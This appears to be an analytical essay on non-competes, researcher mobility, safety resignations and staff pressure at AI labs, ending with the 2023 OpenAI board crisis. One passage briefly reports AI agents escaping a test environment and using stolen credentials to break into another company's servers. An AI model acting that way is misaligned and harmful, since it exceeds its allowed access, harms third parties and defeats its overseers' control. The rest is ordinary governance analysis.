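The survey can't prove that the clauses caused people to stay, since employers who use them may differ from those who don't. But it does suggest that California's compulsory letters to staff are sensible. AI researchers are probably harder to frighten than the average worker, because a rival that wants to hire one badly enough will pay for a lawyer. Researchers who resign on principle without another job don't have that help, so an unenforceable clause may be most effective against them.

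### Does free movement make employers behave better?

Ferguson made the standard economic argument at the FTC's workshop. If a non-compete makes an employee less likely to leave, her employer has less reason to offer better pay or working conditions, and she has less power to demand them. The evidence on pay broadly supports him. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2021 study which found that stricter enforcement reduced earnings by up to 4%. The restraint hypothesis extends the argument from pay to safety. It holds only if staff use their bargaining power to demand caution and management actually becomes more cautious, rather than just appearing to.

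Huasheng Gao, Huai Zhang and Jin Zhang (2018) give a reason to doubt the second condition. They studied earnings management, in which a company picks accounting estimates that make its profits look better than they are. Employees worry about working for a company in decline, so managers who fear losing staff have a motive to make profits look better. They tested this using a legal doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which some US state courts have adopted and others have rejected. It lets an employer stop a former employee from taking a similar job at a rival, on the grounds that she would inevitably use the former employer's secrets there. When a state's courts adopted the doctrine, staff found it harder to leave, and companies based there inflated their earnings less.

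In this case, the fear of losing staff made employers less honest. An AI lab that feared losing researchers might also publish reassuring safety reports or play down a worrying test result to keep their trust. The comparison has limits. Accounting researchers estimate earnings management from unusual patterns in a company's accounts, which investors read as well as employees. AI researchers may also be harder to mislead about safety than ordinary staff are about profits, if they can see the test results.

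Evidence from American financial advisers is more favourable to free movement. Christopher Clifford and William Gerken (2021) studied brokerage firms that joined a pact allowing departing advisers to take their clients with them. After a firm joined, its advisers earned more professional qualifications and received fewer customer complaints. Once advisers could keep their clients, they had more reason to treat them well. That incentive is much weaker at an AI lab. Clients can leave an adviser when they know she has served them badly, but the strangers whom a reckless release might harm have no such relationship with the researchers who worked on it.

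The studies described here support the claim that non-competes reduce movement and bargaining power, and they show that mobile staff can change an employer's conduct for better or worse. None of them measures a safety decision, such as delaying a release or stopping a training run, so evidence on whether researchers' mobility has made any AI lab more careful has to come from the labs' own history.

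### Know-how moves with people

The case for free movement in most industries is that it spreads useful knowledge. Lobel and Lemley argue that California's ban on non-competes led to more and faster innovation because employees could take good ideas their employer did not want to other companies. In AI, the unwanted idea might be a training method that a lab shelved because it seemed dangerous. A researcher who disagreed with that decision could take the method to a competitor, using the same freedom that lets a worried colleague resign in protest.

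Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure how much know-how workers carry between companies when they change jobs. They used job titles and descriptions to identify about 1.2 million AI workers in about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023, then traced their moves between employers. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they calculated how AI-intensive its recruits' previous employers were. They then estimated whether companies that hired from more AI-intensive employers had higher sales, after controlling for materials, capital and labour.

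The estimate implies that a company whose recruits came from employers with a 10% higher share of AI staff had slightly higher sales, by about 0.05%. The authors compare this with earlier estimates for IT workers in general, who make up about 2% of the workforce, while AI staff make up 0.2%. They estimate that the gain from AI hiring, relative to the number of workers involved, is two to three times the gain from IT hiring.

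Successful companies may recruit from better places, which would produce the same pattern without any transfer of knowledge. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this using differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect who can move but don't directly affect how good the hiring company is. The results were in the same direction, and the overall pattern held when they excluded companies based in California.

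The paper also reports that the gains came mainly from hiring people from "flat" organisations, meaning those with few layers of management. It measures flatness by dividing a company's headcount by its number of management levels, counting at most twelve levels. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels therefore scores far higher than one with 1,000 employees and five. Because the measure may largely reflect size, the finding is weak evidence about AI labs with a few thousand staff, even if they have few layers of management. Sales are also a poor guide to dangerous capability, and most of the companies in the sample used AI without building frontier models.

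Even so, know-how very likely moves between the labs with their researchers, and that makes it harder for a leading lab to pause without losing its lead. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend four of them on safety work. It would still be five months ahead afterwards. If researchers hired from the lab had already helped the rival catch up by three months, the same pause would leave a lead of only two months, and the lab's managers might well skip it. One former Google employee described the mood to Business Insider as an "insane race", in which people feel that being six months ahead could make all the difference.

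Safety techniques also spread when researchers change labs. A researcher who has learned how to test models for deception can teach a second lab to do it, and a twelve-month non-compete would delay that as well as the spread of capabilities. Non-competes also wouldn't stop capability know-how from spreading through published papers, investors or conversations between friends at different labs.

Economists disagree about the total effect on innovation. The Department for Business and Trade cites FTC estimates that a US ban on non-competes would increase patenting by 20% to 34% a year, while research spending might stay the same or fall by up to 8.1%. The increase in patenting would be welcome in most industries, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than labs can make it safe would consider at least part of it harmful.

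A non-compete that applied only to rival labs would slow the spread of capabilities and leave researchers free to join a regulator or a university. But it would also remove the threat that puts the most pressure on a lab, which is that its researchers will leave for a rival. If researchers mostly use that threat to demand more computing power and faster releases, as the acceleration hypothesis suggests, removing it would take away little protection. If they use it to insist on caution, the non-compete would shield the lab's managers from pressure that might restrain them.

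### What employers use instead

British employers would probably respond to limits on non-competes with more garden leave, as Ward-Brennan argues. The Employment Lawyers Association had earlier called a three-month cap a "blunt instrument" and warned that employers' workarounds could restrict workers even more, according to City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour's non-compete shake-up*. The warning has some merit, because DeepMind could replace a twelve-month non-compete with twelve months' notice and keep a researcher away from rivals for just as long. The government's plan to limit notice periods would prevent this, if the plan survives consultation with industry.

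Employers could also restrict leavers through share plans. The cap proposed in 2023 would have applied to employment contracts but apparently not to non-competes in share schemes or shareholders' agreements, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Enforceability of non-compete clauses*. The law firm suggested that employers consider asking managers to buy shares and sign such agreements. It also advised them to check that an employee's shares can stop vesting when she gives notice, since her employment might run for another twelve months. The researcher in the earlier example, whose units vest at 300 a quarter, would then lose 1,200 units over twelve months of garden leave. Someone who earns most of her money in equity can therefore lose much of her pay on garden leave, even if she receives her full salary.

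In California, employers rely more on trade secret law. The state's courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, so an employer has to show that a former employee has misused its secrets or threatens to, not just that the employee knows them. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. Such a suit challenges how a company recruits, and it could make hiring from Apple slower and riskier even though those employees were free to leave.

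Trade secret claims can have serious consequences for individuals. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017 over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Most people who change jobs don't take documents, but a researcher can't always tell which parts of what she knows a former employer would call a secret. A lab with a large legal budget can also make her next employer nervous without winning in court.

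Large companies can also hire a whole team from a start-up without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, chiefly for a licence to its models. The payment compensates the start-up's investors, who might otherwise sue over the loss of its people and secrets. Britain's competition authority decided it could review the Inflection deal as a merger, then cleared it.

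These deals remove much of the risk of leaving first, because colleagues move together and the new employer settles with the old one. A safety team could in principle leave a lab in the same way. But buyers have so far paid for people who can build better models, and a group that wanted to slow development would be unlikely to attract a similar offer. The money also doesn't guarantee that recruits will stay. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal that brought Noam Shazeer back from his start-up, Character.AI, and two years later he left for OpenAI.

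## What safety resignations and staff pressure have changed

Researchers often move between labs, and few of them leave over safety. Shazeer's second departure from Google was unusually expensive for the company, but a lab that already loses a tenth or a fifth of its researchers each year may barely notice a few who resign on principle.

### How often researchers change labs

The venture capital firm SignalFire publishes the most widely quoted retention figures. Using a database of more than 650 million professionals, SignalFire (2025) put Anthropic's staff retention at 80%. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, that is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Zeki Data, a British company, produced newer figures in August 2026 from public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced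 engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table combines the two sets.

| Lab | Staff kept for two years (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in researchers and engineers (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
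| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

OpenAI lost a third of its recruits in two years, or about 18% a year. Anthropic lost about 11% a year, a little above the 9% that SignalFire (2026) found among engineers at the largest technology companies. But Anthropic was a small, young company when it hired those recruits, and all the lab figures predate the bidding war of 2025.

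Zeki's ratios are harder to interpret, because a fast-growing lab hires many people for each one it loses, even if it loses a lot. If OpenAI's research staff grew by 97% in 2025 and it hired 5.7 people for every departure, a net gain of 4.7, then departures came to 97% ÷ 4.7, or about 21% of the staff it had at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 7% for Anthropic. These are rough estimates, since the growth rates may be averages over several years, but both databases suggest that OpenAI loses people at a considerably higher rate than Anthropic.

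Anthropic has also gained staff from its rivals. According to SignalFire figures in Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire found some of this unsurprising because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

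Their reasons matter more for safety than their number. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. None of these reasons concerns safety, and the frustration at being behind suggests that some staff wanted Google to move faster. Zeki's founder noted that the losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers. That would fit Stern's finding that scientists value the freedom to publish, although Meta and Microsoft were bidding for the same people at the time.

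Some of the best-known researchers have left to start companies. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. Start-ups also have trouble keeping people, partly because they can't match the largest labs' cash pay and partly because employees may see start-up stock options as riskier (Fortune, 2026). Four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, had previously led safety work at OpenAI. Axios relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

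### Leaving OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

The group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Several of them had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. Dario Amodei told Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he left because of distrust and dishonesty. Their departure did not slow OpenAI, which kept building larger models and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

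The founders probably affected OpenAI more by building Anthropic than by leaving. Worried researchers at OpenAI could now move to a well-funded lab with similar work and pay, which should have made OpenAI's managers more willing to make concessions. But Anthropic was also a strong new competitor, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

The next large group left in 2024. OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. According to the law and security publication Lawfare, he also complained that his team had struggled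 to get computing power.

OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once, and some of its members moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. The company also created a safety and security committee that month to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) described both steps. Leike had wanted more computing power and a higher priority for safety research, but OpenAI added oversight instead. That may have been a real gain, since the committee still existed more than two years later, when dismissed researchers appealed to it. But it did not directly help the research that Leike thought the company was neglecting.

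Resignations continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April without signing OpenAI's exit contract, told Goldman that about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI remained. He said those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

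If losing a safety researcher costs a lab $10 million, the hypothetical figure used earlier, fourteen departures would cost $140 million, compared with a gain of $2 billion from the disputed release. The fourteen people left OpenAI one by one over several months, so its managers never had to weigh the loss of all of them against any single decision.

One departure also helped cause another, which is the kind of loss of internal critics that Hirschman worried about. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, saying he could be more effective outside. His colleague Rosie Campbell then resigned, and PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Brundage's departure and the closure of the AGI Readiness team were among her reasons.

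### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the world was in peril. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and argued in the *New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated. OpenAI also disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, that week, according to intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). Neither resignation appears to have reversed anything. OpenAI had already introduced the advertising Hitzig objected to, and Anthropic dropped the hard pause from its safety policy that year.

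Public concern grew in July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability, so he was among the staff whose departure should hurt a lab most. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he was leaving the industry altogether, so no rival would gain from his skills.

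Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. He said in Axios' *Scoop* that staff there must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left after four. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised just as sharply. His warning is more credible because it went against his financial interests, though it could still be wrong.

Within five days, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Paddo attributes the difference to what Coxon's colleagues did next. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account broadly accurate. US senator Ted Cruz described the posts as scary. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting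 a bill for a pause, which he had begun before Coxon resigned.

Anthropic officially replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised some of the same dangers, and he then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Coxon thought that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and proposed that Anthropic set its own pace with outside evaluators watching.

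paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement changed nothing. That seems a little harsh, because Anthropic did give METR access to internal data that autumn. But the Hugging Face break-in had already given Anthropic a strong reason to invite evaluators in, and four days is a short time in which to change a company's strategy and write an essay about it.

Coxon's resignation also gave Anthropic no specific decision to reconsider, because he was objecting to the race between AI labs, which no single lab can end. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. An employee who resigns over a planned release, by contrast, can demand that her employer delay it.

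David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was nearly as broad. Robinson, who had led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches, announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

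OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety measures, but it made no new commitments. The News International mentioned a pause in OpenAI's training at about the same time, but the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents with OpenAI's agents are more likely causes than an essay that had only just appeared. Robinson's departure may matter more for the experience OpenAI lost. After three and a half years, he was among its longest-serving employees, and a successor would need time to learn which test results to distrust.

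### Pressure from people who stayed

Employees who kept their jobs seem to have achieved more specific changes. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had moved from resisting state AI regulation towards working with legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring about this shift. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put safeguards on the most powerful models, and did not change its position when Kokotajlo and another former employee protested.

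OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give a further $25 million to a political group that favours the AI industry. Some of the company's researchers had openly criticised the group. Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two sides' dispute earlier in the year.

OpenAI explained its change of policy differently. A spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had noticed the political backlash against AI and the growing scrutiny of safety incidents, and had decided to shape regulation they could no longer prevent.

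An OpenAI investor came closest to stating the restraint hypothesis when they told Axios that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is one anonymous opinion, but investors have money at stake and little reason to exaggerate employees' power. The opinion also fits Gehlbach's prediction of early concessions.

Petitions gave managers a rough count of how many people cared. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed one titled *Pacing the Frontier*, including 394 at OpenAI, according to a letter by three former OpenAI researchers. But employees give up far less by signing a petition than by resigning. If managers believed that one signatory in fifty would resign, 394 signatures would represent about eight departures, too few to stop the release in the earlier example.

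The petition may have had more effect on the language of the debate. Jasmine Wang, a safety employee at OpenAI and one of the three, coined the term "pacing", according to their letter. Amodei, the head of a rival lab, later used the word in the title of his essay, but for something milder than a halt.

The concessions Curi described cost much less than delaying a release would. Brockman's $25 million is only about 1% of the gain in the $2 billion example, and a lab may give up very little by endorsing a bill at the last moment if the bill was likely to pass anyway. The California endorsement might still prove important, because an audit law could eventually force a lab to delay a dangerous model. But none of these changes was itself a decision to stop a training run or hold back a model.

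Staff influence has also made the labs harder to negotiate with. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies switched between opposing and supporting proposals, and a source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. If top researchers can effectively veto agreements, they could block a reckless military contract, but if enough of them disliked the terms, they could also block an agreement between labs to slow down.

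### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI showed the limits of this influence around 1 October, when it dismissed three safety staff: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang managed safety programmes. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on an attempt to get companies to agree limits on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

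OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific violations or connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. After the researchers published their version, OpenAI stated that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

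The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say the company was writing its rules while the work was under way. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

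Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, but say the company never put that allegation to them.

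Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Korbak agrees that he shared information with METR, and Wang agrees that she opened the email, but they dispute OpenAI's claim that this was misconduct. A lab does need to protect secrets, partly for safety, since a leaked training method could help a less careful competitor. But if the rules were unclear, OpenAI's managers had wide discretion to decide whose ordinary work counted as a violation.

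The researchers worried most about the effect on others. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. They have an obvious interest in presenting the dismissals this way, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became quieter. Still, the chance of sudden dismissal makes organising riskier, even when the employer has a legitimate reason for each dismissal.

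The letter also asked OpenAI to keep a public commitment that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This is among the most concrete safety commitments of the period, and the researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict METR's access. Even with such access, evaluators may learn little if employees worry that answering their questions frankly could get them fired.

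### Which changes staff caused

Altman's promise shows how hard it is to assign credit. He made it four days after Coxon resigned, about two weeks after METR published its report on Hugging Face, and on the same day as Amodei's essay. Any of these could have prompted it, as could fear of regulation. Even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, OpenAI would still have needed to reassure the public after its agents broke into another company's servers.

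The case for staff influence is strongest where employees asked for something specific, management was free to refuse, and the result matched the request. Brockman's donation fits these conditions best. Researchers had criticised the political group by name, and he could cancel the payment without affecting the company's products. Even here, he may have acted because the group had become a public embarrassment, partly through the researchers' criticism.

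Staff probably affected the timing and extent of OpenAI's shift on state regulation more than its direction. Regulation looked inevitable by 2026, and companies usually try to influence the details of rules they can't prevent. Objections from researchers who are hard to replace would make it harder for OpenAI to hold out until the end, and could decide its position on a disputed bill. OpenAI also had critics in 2024 and opposed SB 1047 anyway, which fits this account. But its technology, its safety record and the politics had all changed by 2026, so the comparison can't isolate the influence of staff.

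Staff seem to have made it harder for Anthropic's leaders to back down after refusing the Pentagon. Once employees had publicly supported the refusal, a compromise would have angered the people the company depends on. Staff can hold managers to an existing commitment more easily than they can persuade them to adopt a new one, because they can point to the company's own words.

Public resignations have led to much less visible change. The safety committee that OpenAI formed in 2024 is the most likely result of one, because it came within weeks of Leike's departure and dealt with what he had complained about. No other resignation led so quickly to a new body or rule, and no lab is known to have cancelled or delayed a particular release because a researcher resigned over it.

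This record probably understates how much influence staff have, because people tend to resign in public after they have lost an argument. If a researcher persuades her manager to spend another month testing a model, she has no reason to resign, and the lab has no reason to announce that it nearly released the model too soon.

Accounts of the successes that do reach the press are also biased. The employees who told Curi about their influence had an interest in seeming influential, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting its policy as its own considered judgement. Both could be sincere, because executives who hear the same objections for months may come to share them and forget who raised them.

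Safety resignations that are not made public are also hard to identify, because the databases behind the mobility figures record where and when people worked, but not why they left. A researcher who moves to a university because she no longer trusts her employer looks the same in Zeki's data as one who wants to teach. Some researchers keep their reasons private because they have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and others because they still own shares in it or hope to work with former colleagues again. Of the roughly fourteen safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, only a few publicly explained why, and even Kokotajlo, who knew many of them, could not say why each of them had left.

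## The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, apparently in part because some directors did not trust him to run a company with a safety mission. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave together unless he returned, and the board gave in within two days. Staff had therefore used the threat against the people whose job was to restrain the company. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's safety researchers left one by one.

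### Five days in November

At the time, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its business. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says the directors appear to have had no duty except to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo.

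Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission and lost before a jury in May 2026. Sutskever had waited until several directors left and most of the remaining ones were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the outside directors, at their request, a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial report *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

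OpenAI's board told Sam Altman he was fired in a video call at noon on Friday 17 November. In public, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it named Mira Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, learned of the decision a few minutes before the announcement.

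Investors and senior managers spent the weekend pressing the board to change its mind. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The board also held very brief talks with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever strongly disliked the idea but recalled that the other directors were more supportive. He said the talks ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

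On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on Monday that he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

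The staff letter appeared the same day. Gulf News relayed an early count of as many as 500 signatures, and by evening there were more than 700. The signatories threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. He now said he "deeply regrets" his role (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

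The board agreed late on Tuesday to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other directors left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Why the threat worked

In the earlier formula, the number leaving and the loss per departure were both near their maximum, so the threat could work even if the board doubted that most people would carry it out.

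Many of the employees who signed the letter probably would not have resigned. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign" (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). A former employee later told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Most employees did not want to work for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic.

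Microsoft made the staff's bluff about resigning believable by assuring them that it had jobs for all of them. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, also offered to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Microsoft had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could have continued much of their work. Nobody had to go first, because hundreds of colleagues signed the letter on the same day and none of them had to resign unless the board refused its demands.

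OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. Fortune (2023) warned that Microsoft might lose part of its investment and that venture capitalists could lose the most. This explains why investors wanted Altman back, but the directors had no duty to investors and could have accepted those losses. Toner's remark suggests that at least one director was willing to consider doing so.

The threat had force even against a director who cared only about safety, because the staff would have kept building powerful AI under Altman at Microsoft, where Nadella, as he later testified, was responsible to shareholders. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, said in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that Altman's removal might shift rapid commercialisation out of OpenAI rather than slow it. By Monday the board's realistic choices were to let Altman return to OpenAI under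 a new nonprofit board or to let him go to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee him.

Accounts differ on how far Microsoft meant to force the outcome. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and described the hiring plans as a contingency, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Fried and Reiter cite reports from the time that Microsoft applied considerable pressure in private. In either case, the job offers would have strengthened the staff's position.

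### The share sale that the crisis put at risk

The dismissal came a few weeks before many employees expected to become rich by selling shares in a tender offer. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The previous sale, around April 2023, valued the company at $27 billion, according to The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer*. Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million in April would be worth about $3.2 million at the new valuation.

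The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, although former employees and other shareholders could sell too.

The share sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought the price would fall. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that once Altman returned, the sale was back on track at the original valuation and likely to close the next month. Thrive had campaigned for his return, so employees knew that the investor about to buy their shares wanted the same outcome they did.

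### Why so many people signed

Some employees admitted that money mattered. One told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of the same article, puts equity packages at about $2 million over four years, on top of salaries that typically started at $300,000. Microsoft had verbally promised to match this pay, but some staff doubted that it would. Employees therefore had a financial reason to threaten to leave for Microsoft and to hope they would not have to go.

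This explanation fits Sutskever less well. His stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, yet he had worked for Altman's removal. He testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity. But he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, so he may not have realised how much he was risking when he voted.

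Loyalty to Altman must have motivated some people. Kreps spoke of his "walk-on-water aura" and his record of attracting investment. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But loyalty can't explain why the two most senior signatories signed. Murati, one of the two, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. She supported his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

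The board's silence made Altman's side more persuasive. Employees heard that he had not been candid, but not what he had concealed or why it mattered. The directors gave a fuller account in court more than two years later. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and said the board could not trust what Altman told it. Toner described a similar pattern of behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive anyone on the board.

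Some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. In the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter pointed out that if the boss came back, anyone who had refused would be on a very short list of people who disliked him. This explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 500, since the first people to sign had no majority to fear. Even the rise in signatures during Monday may only mean that some people read the letter later than others.

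Others may sincerely have believed that the board was endangering the mission. Sutskever is the best evidence for this, because he had wanted Altman gone and then reversed himself. He said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that this was definitely not one of them. At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company. An employee could support OpenAI's charter and still think that the directors were about to wreck the organisation meant to carry it out, so the forum commenter went too far in concluding that nearly all the staff must oppose the charter.

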